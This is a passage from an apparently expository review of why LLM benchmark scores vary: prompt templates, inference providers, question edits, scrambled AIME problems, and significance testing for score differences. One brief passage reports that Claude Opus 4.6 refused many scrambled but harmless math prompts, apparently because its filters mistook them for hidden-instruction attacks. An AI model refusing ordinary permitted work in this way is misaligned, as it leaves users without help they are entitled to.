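Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained these models on text in which answers directly follow questions. A bare question would then resemble the training text more closely than a question in a template. They know that the training data included question-and-answer pairs, but not how Alibaba arranged them.

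They also write that templates destroy the model's ability, which is too strong, at least for the score of zero. A few extra sentences would not leave a model that solves 69% of MATH-500 unable to solve any of those problems. The model more likely wrote something other than a solution, or put its answers where the grading program did not find them.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, by contrast, score best with their own chat template and a mathematical instruction, and worse with no template. No single choice is therefore fair to both base and instruction-tuned models. Sending every model the bare question favours Qwen's base models, and using a chat template for every model puts the Qwen base models at a disadvantage.

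### Gains that start from a low baseline

This matters most when researchers report how much a new training method improves a model. Many of them start from a Qwen base model and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that meet some standard, usually a correct final answer. The reported gain is the score after training minus the score before. A bad template lowers only the score before training, because the model learns to work with the template during training. Part of the reported gain therefore comes from fixing a problem that the researchers created.

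Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B Qwen model with each of the three prompts. With a suitable set of training questions, it averaged about 40% on five mathematics benchmarks in every case. The starting points were very different:

| Prompt | Average before training | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 32 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 16 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 7 |

A paper that used the R1 template could report that training made the model five times as accurate, even though deleting the template would have produced most of that improvement without any training.

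In a 2025 analysis of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this kind of error is common. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than Alibaba or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in the better measurement. Chandak and colleagues list unsuitable formats, poor answer extraction, the wrong temperature and low output limits as likely causes.

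Their best-known example is *Spurious Rewards*, a paper that reported large gains on MATH-500 even when the rewards had nothing to do with correct answers. It started from a score of about 49% for Qwen 2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model, which would shrink every gain by about 15 points:

| What the training rewarded | Published gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
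| Correct answers | 28.8 | 14 |
| Answers that match the model's own majority vote | 26.5 | 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9 |
| Correct answers to a single training question | 24.4 | 9 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | 6 |
| The requested format | 16.4 | 1 |

The last column is a rough guide because it compares scores from two different test set-ups. A better set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores, so the true gains may be larger than shown. Checking this requires testing both versions of the model under the same good conditions, which is possible only if the researchers publish the trained models, as Chandak and colleagues ask them to do.

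Still, the published gain from rewarding only the format was 16.4 points, even though such a reward carries no information about which answers are correct. The untrained model was therefore probably losing many points because of how it formatted its answers. Consistent with this, the same methods often failed on Llama and OLMo models, which do not share Qwen's unusual response to templates.

Reinforcement learning can still raise scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, while the version that Liu and colleagues had trained scored 79.4%. The gain would have looked about twice as large if the baseline had been the 50.6% that the original model scored with the Qwen-Math template. Reporting only the gain would also hide that Alibaba's own instruction-trained version already scored higher, at 82.9%.

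### The company that runs the model

An open model's score can depend on which company provides access to it, even though in theory every provider offers the same product. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through many providers, with four runs for each combination and everything else unchanged. Scores differed between providers for every model, although the size of the difference varied.

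Some failures were easy to notice. Providers refused requests when too many arrived at once, most often with GLM-4.6, and a few answers ran past the ten-minute time limit. It was harder to notice that several providers returned empty or incomplete answers and that some cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA questions, so Epoch AI had to exclude providers that did not allow that many.

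Another fault affected the reasoning setting of gpt-oss, which lets users choose low, medium or high effort. When Epoch AI sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers, the setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock. The model therefore performed the same at all three levels, which no one could have detected from a single score.

Epoch AI concludes that the provider is the largest source of variation in benchmark results, particularly for open models, and that newly released models are affected most. Its own prompt test had found no significant effect on gpt-oss. The conclusion is reasonable for reasoning models, but Epoch AI's treatment of failed requests widens the gaps between providers. It retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, so a model that would score 80% scores 72% if a tenth of its requests still fail.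 Epoch AI does not treat errors this way in its regular benchmark results, and an evaluator who repeats failed requests until they succeed would see smaller gaps. Repeating requests does not help when a provider ignores a setting, because the provider reports no error.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and providers, found large differences on AIME 2025 as well. It ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort 32 times with each provider. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores in mid-August and again a few days later:

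| Provider | First median | Median on 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |

With 32 runs, chance would move a median by about a point, or occasionally by one question. Azure's gap of four questions arose because its old software ran the model at medium effort when high effort was requested. Its score rose to 93.3% after Microsoft updated the software. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, so its low score is probably due more to compression than to a fault.

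Amazon Bedrock trailed the leading provider by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, less than its 10-point gap on AIME, according to ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*. AIME solutions tend to be longer, which gives software errors more room to accumulate. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, uses AIME 2025 to check providers for this reason. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and others. Users had caused many of the strange scores by choosing the wrong temperature or top-p, so the company now enforces both settings on its own service when the model reasons.

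OpenRouter uses GPQA Diamond in the same way, to detect faulty services. In November 2026, its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard listed 150 models, with Gemini 4 Argon first at 96.5%. The last model scored 10.3%, far below what blind guessing would score, so many of its answers must have been missing or unreadable. Two other models had standard deviations above 13 points, although chance alone cannot produce more than 3.6 points on 198 questions. Unless those runs covered only some of the questions, something other than the model was changing between runs.

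*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) surveys such services and concludes that a measurement describes a particular combination of provider, model, task and time. The time matters because providers fix faults and introduce new ones, as the Azure and Amazon scores suggest.

Scores can also depend on whether questions are sent through an API, the software connection evaluators normally use, or the chat website most of the public uses. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API. Adding leaked system prompts or changing the sampling and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap. The developers do not disclose exactly which model answers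 on the website, so slightly different models may account for some of the gap. The gap could also be smaller on the full GSM8K test, since the study used a selection of especially informative questions.

### The effects side by side

| Setting | Where tested | Average shift, in points | Largest shift | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template for a base model | Qwen 2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | – | 69.0 | yes |
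| Provider, same model | gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | – | 13.3 (56.6 with the compressed version) | yes |
| Option letters out of order | 20 models, GPQA Diamond | 9.8 | 16.0 | yes |
| Correct answer moved from A | 20 models, GPQA Diamond | 6.2 | 12.4 | yes |
| Temperature from 0 to 1 | nine models, three mathematics benchmarks | – | 15 | probably |
| Chat website instead of API | seven systems, nine benchmarks | 3.4 | – | yes, on average |
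| Copy of the exam | 20 models, AIME 2025 | 1.9 | 3.9 | probably, but small |
| Copy of the exam | 20 models, AIME 2024 | 1.4 | 2.4 | unclear |
| Top-p from 0 to 1 | nine models, three mathematics benchmarks | – | 8 | no sign of it |
| Instruction before or after the question | 20 models, AIME 2024 | 1.0 | 3.0 | hardly |
| Two graphics cards instead of one | 16 models, AIME and GPQA Diamond | 0.4 to 1.0 | 2.2 | no sign of it |

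## What happens when the question itself is altered?

Typos and similar small edits usually lower a model's score by several percentage points, but a good paraphrase has almost no effect on most models. Edits that break words into fragments can cause very large drops because they make the question nearly unreadable to some models. Scores also fall when edits change the question's numbers or setting, but memorisation or added difficulty may explain those drops.

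### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice tests, including GPQA and MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt and leaves the question unchanged. Added context includes giving the model a persona or making an emotional appeal. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o rewrote each question, and about 98% of three annotators' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The remaining edits change single words by introducing typos, splitting or merging words, inserting extra spaces or deleting stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

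The table shows how far the most harmful edit in each group lowered a model's average score on the six tests.

| Model | Score without edits | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
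| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

(Drops are in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples. "None" means that all three kinds of paraphrase raised the score.)

Word-level edits had the most consistent effect, with every model losing between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Some of that loss may come from missing information, because many lists of stop words include "not", and deleting it from "Which of these is not a metal?" changes the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations and found an average similarity of 0.96 between numerical representations of the original and edited texts. That check could easily miss such a change, because deleting a single "not" would barely lower the similarity.

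Adding quotation marks caused the largest drop in the table, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1-8B. With worked examples in the prompt, the same edit lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.3 points. Quotation marks are unlikely to make questions this much harder. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7%, about half the score expected from blind guessing, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable. Claude and GPT-5 lost less than two points with any kind of padding.

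The test set-up mattered about as much as the most harmful edit. Qwen3-32B scored 54.8% on the unedited questions in an earlier set of results and 81.5% in the revised results. The questions were the same, so something else about the test must have caused the 27-point difference.

GPT-5's losses also look odd, because they vary so little across edits. It lost 3.5 to 5.7 points under nine very different edits, ranging from a persona to spaces around punctuation marks, while Claude lost 0 to 6.5 points under the same nine. A loss this uniform could come from a difference between test sessions, for example if the unedited and padded questions ran under slightly different conditions from the rest. Rerunning the unedited test would help to check this.

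A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, although even a swap between two closely matched models counts as a change. Padding the question with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most, but the effects of these edits are also the hardest to trust.

### The results on GSM8K

The accuracy tables include GPQA only as part of the six-test average, but they list GSM8K separately for two models. On GSM8K the models wrote out their answers:

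| Edit | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 53.8 |
| Word-level | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Padding | 20.5 | 49.2 |
| Added context | 53.7 | 65.6 |

Romanou and colleagues see Qwen's fall from 65.1% to 20.5% as a sign of unstable reasoning, since padding does not damage the question. But the scores without any edits are far too low. LLaMA 3.2-3B, with less than a twentieth of Llama 3.3-70B's parameters, scored between 72% and 78% on GSM8K in the RCScore tests. The 70B model was therefore probably solving many problems it got no credit for.

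Llama 3.3-70B also gained 11.8 points from added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal. This context contains no arithmetic, so the score may have risen only because the grading program found more of the model's answers. Padding could have caused the program to find fewer of Qwen's answers.

Editing the question can also damage the output directly. Word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37.2% to 0.9%. When the prompt contained split words, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", which is not a valid variable name.

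### How much of the variance comes from the prompt?

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits and how much comes from some questions being harder than others. They record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, with a row for every question and a column for every version of the prompt. In the invented example below, the model answers four questions in four versions:

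| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Row average | Variance within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *Yᵢⱼ* is the result on question *i* with version *j*, and *Ȳᵢ* is the average of row *i*, then the total variance is

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i(\bar{Y}_i)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

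Half of the sixteen results are correct, so the total variance is 0.25. The four row averages have a variance of 0.125, which is the difficulty part. The variances within the rows average 0.125, which is the brittleness part. The brittleness score is the brittleness part divided by the total variance, or 50%.

Yet this model scores exactly 50% with every version of the prompt, so a high brittleness score does not mean that the benchmark score moves much. If a model's accuracy had a standard deviation of five points across versions, that would contribute a variance of only 0.0025, or 1% of the total in this example. Almost all of the rest would come from answers that flip between right and wrong in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

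In the published results, edits to the question account for roughly half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. On GPQA and MMLU, they account for more than half across all models. These figures are useful for judging single answers, but they are little help in deciding how far to trust a model's average.

The formula also does not separate the effect of an edit from randomness in the model's answers. Each version of the prompt ran only once, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two. In the 64 runs by Zhu and colleagues, such randomness made up nearly four fifths of the smallest DeepSeek model's variance on GPQA Diamond. If someone labelled 16 of those runs as 16 different prompts, the formula would attribute about three quarters of the variance to brittleness, although the prompt never changed.

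This objection applies less to the open models. For the multiple-choice tests, Romanou and colleagues say they compared the probabilities that these models assigned to each option. This method involves no random draws, so a second run should give nearly the same results. But when a model can't answer a question, it may assign all four options similar probabilities, and then any small edit can change which one has the highest probability. Suppose a model always answers 20% of the questions correctly and its guesses on the rest change independently with each edit. It scores 40% on average, and with many edits its brittleness score is about 63%.

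Guessing could therefore explain the high brittleness on GPQA. Romanou and colleagues instead suggest that many models have reached levels similar to one another on GPQA and MMLU, so they now differ mainly in robustness. That may be true of MMLU, but it is less convincing for GPQA, where smaller models still have to guess often, especially if they must answer without writing out any reasoning.

A brittleness score also depends on which edits are used. Adding harsher edits raises the score for every model, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set.

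Flips that cancel out in an average no longer do so when someone selects the harmful ones. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* describes a search for edits that lower one model's accuracy but have little effect on others. The chosen edits lowered accuracy by 38 to 44 points in three targeted models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Models used as a reference in the search lost at most 4 points, and models not used in the search lost at most 10. Smaller experiments on GPQA Diamond showed a similar pattern.

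Some of the edits that hurt Qwen3.5-9B's performance corrupted important technical terms, so they may have changed the question. Gemma-3-12B was more vulnerable to near-synonyms and changes in capitalization. The search measures the damage from the worst edits, which is far greater than a typical typo or paraphrase would cause.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Most of the Brittlebench results come from models that did not reason first. Brittlebench ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and asked both GPT-5 and Claude to reply with only a letter. People who use these models for hard questions normally let them work through the problem.

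Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and three of the most harmful word-level edits: typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Accuracy without edits | Accuracy with edits | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

(These averages count every question equally and leave out questions for which the program could not extract an answer, so they are not comparable with the averages over six tests.)

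Reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy by 0.41 points. With tens of thousands of questions, even this small difference is statistically significant, and Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects slightly against edits. In relative terms, though, the edits raised the share of wrong answers by about a third in both cases, from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it. Reasoning made Claude more accurate on both original and edited questions, but it did not clearly make Claude less sensitive to the edits.

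GPT-5 also graded the quality of Claude's reasoning, and the grades fell by about two points out of 100 when the question contained edits. This may be because the model sometimes misunderstands a garbled question at the start, and careful work afterwards does not correct the misunderstanding.

### Scrambled AIME questions

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the text much more drastically. They transformed the questions of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in 13 ways, all of which a program can reverse exactly:

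| Group | Transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | double negatives; opposites; words wrapped in symbols | "the not not least number" |
| Reversed order | sentences; words; the letters of each word | "dniF eht regetni k" |
| Two problems mixed together | alternating lines, words or characters | "Find Let the ABC integer be" |
| Text in a grid | zigzag across rows; around a rectangle; back and forth in rows or in columns | "Find the" above "k regetni" |

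Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, collecting eight answers per question from each of the three proprietary models and sixteen from each of the five open ones. The prompt explained the rule used to alter the question, except for double negatives, and told the model to restore the question before solving it.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores fell by an average of only 3% and 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to insert hidden instructions. Such refusals would inconvenience users, but they are not evidence of weak mathematical ability, so evaluators should count them separately from wrong answers.

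Among the open models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B's score fell by 53% and Qwen3-30B's by 47%. All the models handled substituted words fairly well, even when the wording was confusing, as in a question about "the most antiprime" number. Open models did much worse when the letters were out of order, and some solved no problems when the characters of two problems alternated.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to normal text. Their results do not establish this, because a model can fail either by misreading the question or by solving it badly. If a model correctly restores a share *d* of the questions and solves a share *a* of those it has restored, its score is roughly

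$$s = d \cdot a$$

Qwen3-30B scored 16% on AIME 2024 when the text of the questions ran back and forth in rows. When the same text ran up and down in columns, it scored about 1%, and Gemini's score fell from 99% to 65%. The mathematics was identical in both layouts, so the difference must come from decoding the text. A model that solves 80% of ordinary questions but can restore only a fifth of the scrambled ones would score 16% with no loss of mathematical ability.

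Undoing these transformations is particularly hard for models because they do not receive text letter by letter. The tokenizer usually encodes a common word such as "number" as one token, but it splits "rebmun" into several unfamiliar pieces. A person with pen and paper can easily undo the transformations, as Golikov and colleagues point out, but a person can see the individual letters. Grading the restored question separately from the final answer would show whether a model failed to restore the question or to solve it.

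The output limit is another possible cause of failure. Each answer could have at most 32,000 tokens, including those used to decode the question, and any answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. With text written around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved no problems, so many of its answers probably hit the limit. The limit does not explain every failure, since Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column layout.

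To eliminate decoding as a factor, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five open models did worse than when they solved a problem on its own. The researchers think the earlier working distracts the model. In the middle and later layers of the models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention (the weight a model gives to earlier text) went to the previous problems while the model worked on the last one. This is consistent with distraction but does not prove that distraction caused the errors. Evaluators normally put one AIME question in each prompt, so the effect should not influence ordinary scores.

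### New names and new numbers

Renaming the variables in a problem changes its text but not the mathematics or the answer. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this to 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. In a question about the volume of a buoy, for example, they might replace the names of the radius and height with unrelated words such as "monument" and "daybreak", strings of random letters, or misleading names that suggest other quantities. Among 18 models, the most harmful type of renaming lowered accuracy by a median of 2.1 points.

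Hao and colleagues also report that models typically failed about 40% of the problems they had solved before renaming. If a model solves half of all problems and then fails 40% of those, it loses 20 points. For its overall score to drop by only two points, it must gain 18 points on problems it had previously failed. Most of these changes therefore cancel out, and some may be noise, since each model attempted each version only once.

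Mirzadeh and colleagues generated the GSM-Symbolic problems from GSM8K questions by changing details such as names and numbers together. They reported that scores dropped by up to 15% on the new versions, and by up to 65% when they added a sentence that looked relevant but was not.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a recent small model, was much less affected. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave it a thousand pairs of original and modified problems, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%. It solved 18 problems only in their original form and 5 only in their modified form. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce such an uneven split about 1% of the time. But the sample contains many versions of the same original problems, so the evidence for a real drop is weaker than a thousand pairs would suggest. One original problem appears eleven times, and Haiku failed two of its modified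 versions. Having Haiku write Python code instead of reasoning in words did not reduce the drop, which was 1.4 and 1.7 points for two such methods.

Even if the 1.3-point drop is real, it may reflect memorisation of GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, rather than prompt sensitivity. Kutakh notes that GSM-Symbolic was also public before Haiku's training ended, so the model may have seen the modified problems too, and the drop could understate memorisation.

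Flaws in the problems make small score differences even harder to interpret. In one problem, Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, her flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she must leave 1.5 feet between plants. She already owns 17 flowers and pays $6 for each new one. Haiku consistently answered about $162, but the answer key lists $342. Kutakh takes this as a sign that the model fundamentally misunderstood the problem, although he also suggests testing such cases on people.

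The model's answer is more sensible than the answer key's. Each flower and the gap after it take up 2.5 feet, which leaves room for 44 flowers, and buying 27 more costs $162. A 45th flower would just fit, since the last one needs no gap after it, and buying it would raise the cost to $168. The key's answer of $342 comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. A model that gives $342 has either interpreted the question differently or memorized the key.

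### Same method, harder problem

Hao and colleagues also rewrote each Putnam problem so that the answer changes but the overall method still works. This lowered accuracy by a median of 10.3 points, about five times as much as renaming did. Strong models also lost accuracy, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 78.4% to 63.5% and OpenAI's o3 from 51.5% to 38.6%. The researchers conclude that the main weakness of current models is in transferring a proof plan to a new setting.

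Added difficulty is another possible explanation. The buoy problem originally asks for the best shape of a buoy with two cones, and the ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. The rewritten version has one cone and leads to this equation for the ratio *x*:

$$15x^3 - 32x^2 + 96x - 128 = 0$$

The plan is the same in both versions, but the second ends in a cubic equation without a neat solution (the only positive one is about 1.552), which leaves more room for mistakes. Some of the drop may also come from memorisation, since Putnam problems and their solutions have been in print for decades.

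Reworked olympiad problems raise the same difficulty. For *IMO-AnswerBench*, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, changed names, numbers and wording to prevent models from relying on memory. They compared the results with those on the original problems:

| Model | Original | Reworked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
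| Grok 4 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 71.4 | 67.9 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 1.8 |

(The paper's text mentions a gap of up to 11.2% for o4-mini, which does not match the 3.5 points in its own table.)

Each score is an average of eight runs, so run-to-run noise in the difference should be no more than about 1.2 points. All five models' scores dropped, and the three largest drops are more than twice as large as that noise, so the reworked problems seem harder for models. Luong and colleagues intended some of the added difficulty. In one combinatorics problem, they added an irrelevant set and an irrelevant function to confuse the models. A person might also take longer to solve that version.

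One of their algebra problems suggests a way to separate memorisation from difficulty. The original asks for the maximum of *x* + *y* + *z* when 16*xyz* = (*x* + *y*)²(*x* + *z*)², and the answer is 4. The reworked version describes the sides of a triangle and includes an extra factor of 2, which raises the answer to 8. A model that repeats the memorised answer will output 4, while one that fails at the harder algebra could output almost any number. Counting the wrong answers that match the original key, across all the problems whose answer changed, would give a rough estimate of how much of the drop is due to memorisation.

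## When does a lead of a few points show a better model?

When two models take a benchmark once each, a lead of a few points is good evidence of a better model only on GSM8K, the largest of the four benchmarks. If both models score near 95% on GSM8K, chance will rarely produce a two-point lead, but on AIME even a twenty-point lead could be luck. Evaluators can detect smaller leads by comparing the models question by question and averaging several runs. These methods deal only with chance, and a lead can also come from a prompt that suits one model or from questions it saw during training.

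### The standard error of a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the standard statistics of experiments to language models, and much of the current advice follows his paper. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and asks which model would do better on the whole pool. If all we have is two scores and their standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

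$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

If two models each score near 90% on GPQA Diamond, each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 3.0 points. By convention, a lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 5.9 points. Chance would produce a gap that large between equally good models 5% of the time.

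This formula treats the models as if they had answered different questions. When both answer the same ones, an easy set helps both, and much of that luck cancels. A paired comparison makes use of this by taking the difference on each question. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same questions, which they usually do.

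Miller illustrates this with two invented models. Galleon leads Dreadnought by 2.5 points on the 5,000 problems of MATH, but trails by 3.1 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, which has grade-school problems in many languages. The paired standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points respectively, so only Galleon's lead on MATH is significant, even though it is the smallest of the three gaps.

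MGSM's 2,500 questions are translations of only 250 problems. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so Miller calculates the error from groups of related questions. Repeated answers to the same question should be grouped in the same way. If all 960 answers from 32 runs of AIME went into the binomial formula, the smallest DeepSeek model would have a standard error of 1.5 points, when the real figure is about 6.

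### A paired comparison, question by question

Suppose two models answer GPQA Diamond once each, with these invented results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 166 | 15 | 181 |
| A wrong | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Total | 170 | 28 | 198 |

Model A scores 91.4% and model B 85.9%, a lead of 5.6 points. The unpaired standard error is 3.2 points, so the lead is 1.75 standard errors and is not statistically significant.

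For the paired comparison, only the 19 questions on which the models disagree matter. If A alone solves *b* questions and B alone solves *c*, the lead is (*b* − *c*)/*Q* and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{Q}}$$

With *b* = 15 and *c* = 4, this is 2.2 points. The same lead is now 2.6 standard errors, which is significant.

A sign test leads to the same conclusion without using the normal distribution. If the models were equally good, each of the 19 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Nineteen tosses split 15 to 4 or more unevenly about 2% of the time.

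This calculation takes a minute, but it requires each model's result on every question, and most published reports contain only the totals. With these same totals, two models' results could differ on as few as 11 questions or as many as 45. The lead would be beyond reasonable doubt if they differed on 11, but not significant if they differed on 45.

### How much pairing and repetition gain

Readers who have only the total scores can use the standard error of one model's score as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the two are usually about the same. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error of the difference by a factor of about √2 relative to an unpaired comparison. In the example above, the paired standard error was 2.2 points,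 and the two models' own standard errors were 2.0 and 2.5.

Wang explains the rule by how a model's chances of success vary across questions. A good fit is a distribution in which the model nearly always solves many questions and nearly always fails many others. If the model's average score is *p*, its score on a single question has variance *p*(1 − *p*), half from randomness in answering and half from differences between questions. If the same questions are hard for two models, the variance from questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The variance from answering adds up across the two models to *p*(1 − *p*), the same as one model's total variance.

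The rule also seems to hold outside mathematics. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, a website with the paper's data, lists 150 models on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks. The typical standard error there is 2.2 points for a single score, 1.9 for a paired difference and 3.1 for an unpaired difference. The rule is least reliable for two models with very different strengths, because less of the noise from the choice of questions cancels.

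The noise left after pairing is mostly run-to-run noise, which averaging over several runs can reduce. Wang used about 1,000 answers per question on MATH-500 and found that the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the paired standard error as run-to-run noise did. At that ratio, averaging ten runs would cut the paired standard error roughly in half. On HumanEval, pairing lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4.

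Before running a test, an evaluator may want to know how large a lead it could find. This depends on its power, the probability that the result will be significant if the lead is real. For 80% power, the true lead must be

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\times \text{SE}_{A-B}$$

The first number is the threshold for significance, and the second is the extra distance that puts four results out of five beyond it.

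| Benchmark | Average of the two scores | One run each, unpaired | One run each, paired | Ten runs each, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year) | 77 | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| MATH-500 | 95 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 95 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

(Smallest lead, in points, that a test detects with 80% power. The paired columns use Wang's rule. The last column also assumes that the ratio for MATH-500 holds on the other three, so it is only a rough guide.)

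More than ten runs gain little. On MATH-500, even an unlimited number would lower the detectable lead only from 1.4 to about 1.2 points.

Miller gives a similar example for a test the size of GPQA Diamond, in which sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. His figures are higher than those in the table mainly because he assumes that models average 50%, where scores vary most. A small error also raises them. He assumes that each model's question averages have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' averages have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their difference is then 1/12, but he uses 1/9. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects his advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. After correction, his example needs about 730 questions to detect a three-point difference,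 instead of 969.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in scores. He imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions, which averaging over repeated runs cannot reduce.

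Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose one model is truly 10 points better than another on AIME-like questions, and both take the exam once. In an unpaired comparison, a lead must exceed 21 points to be significant, which will happen about 15% of the time. Every significant lead in the better model's favor will be more than twice the true one. A reader who sees only the significant results will greatly overestimate the better model's lead.

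### Thirty questions, or scores near 100%

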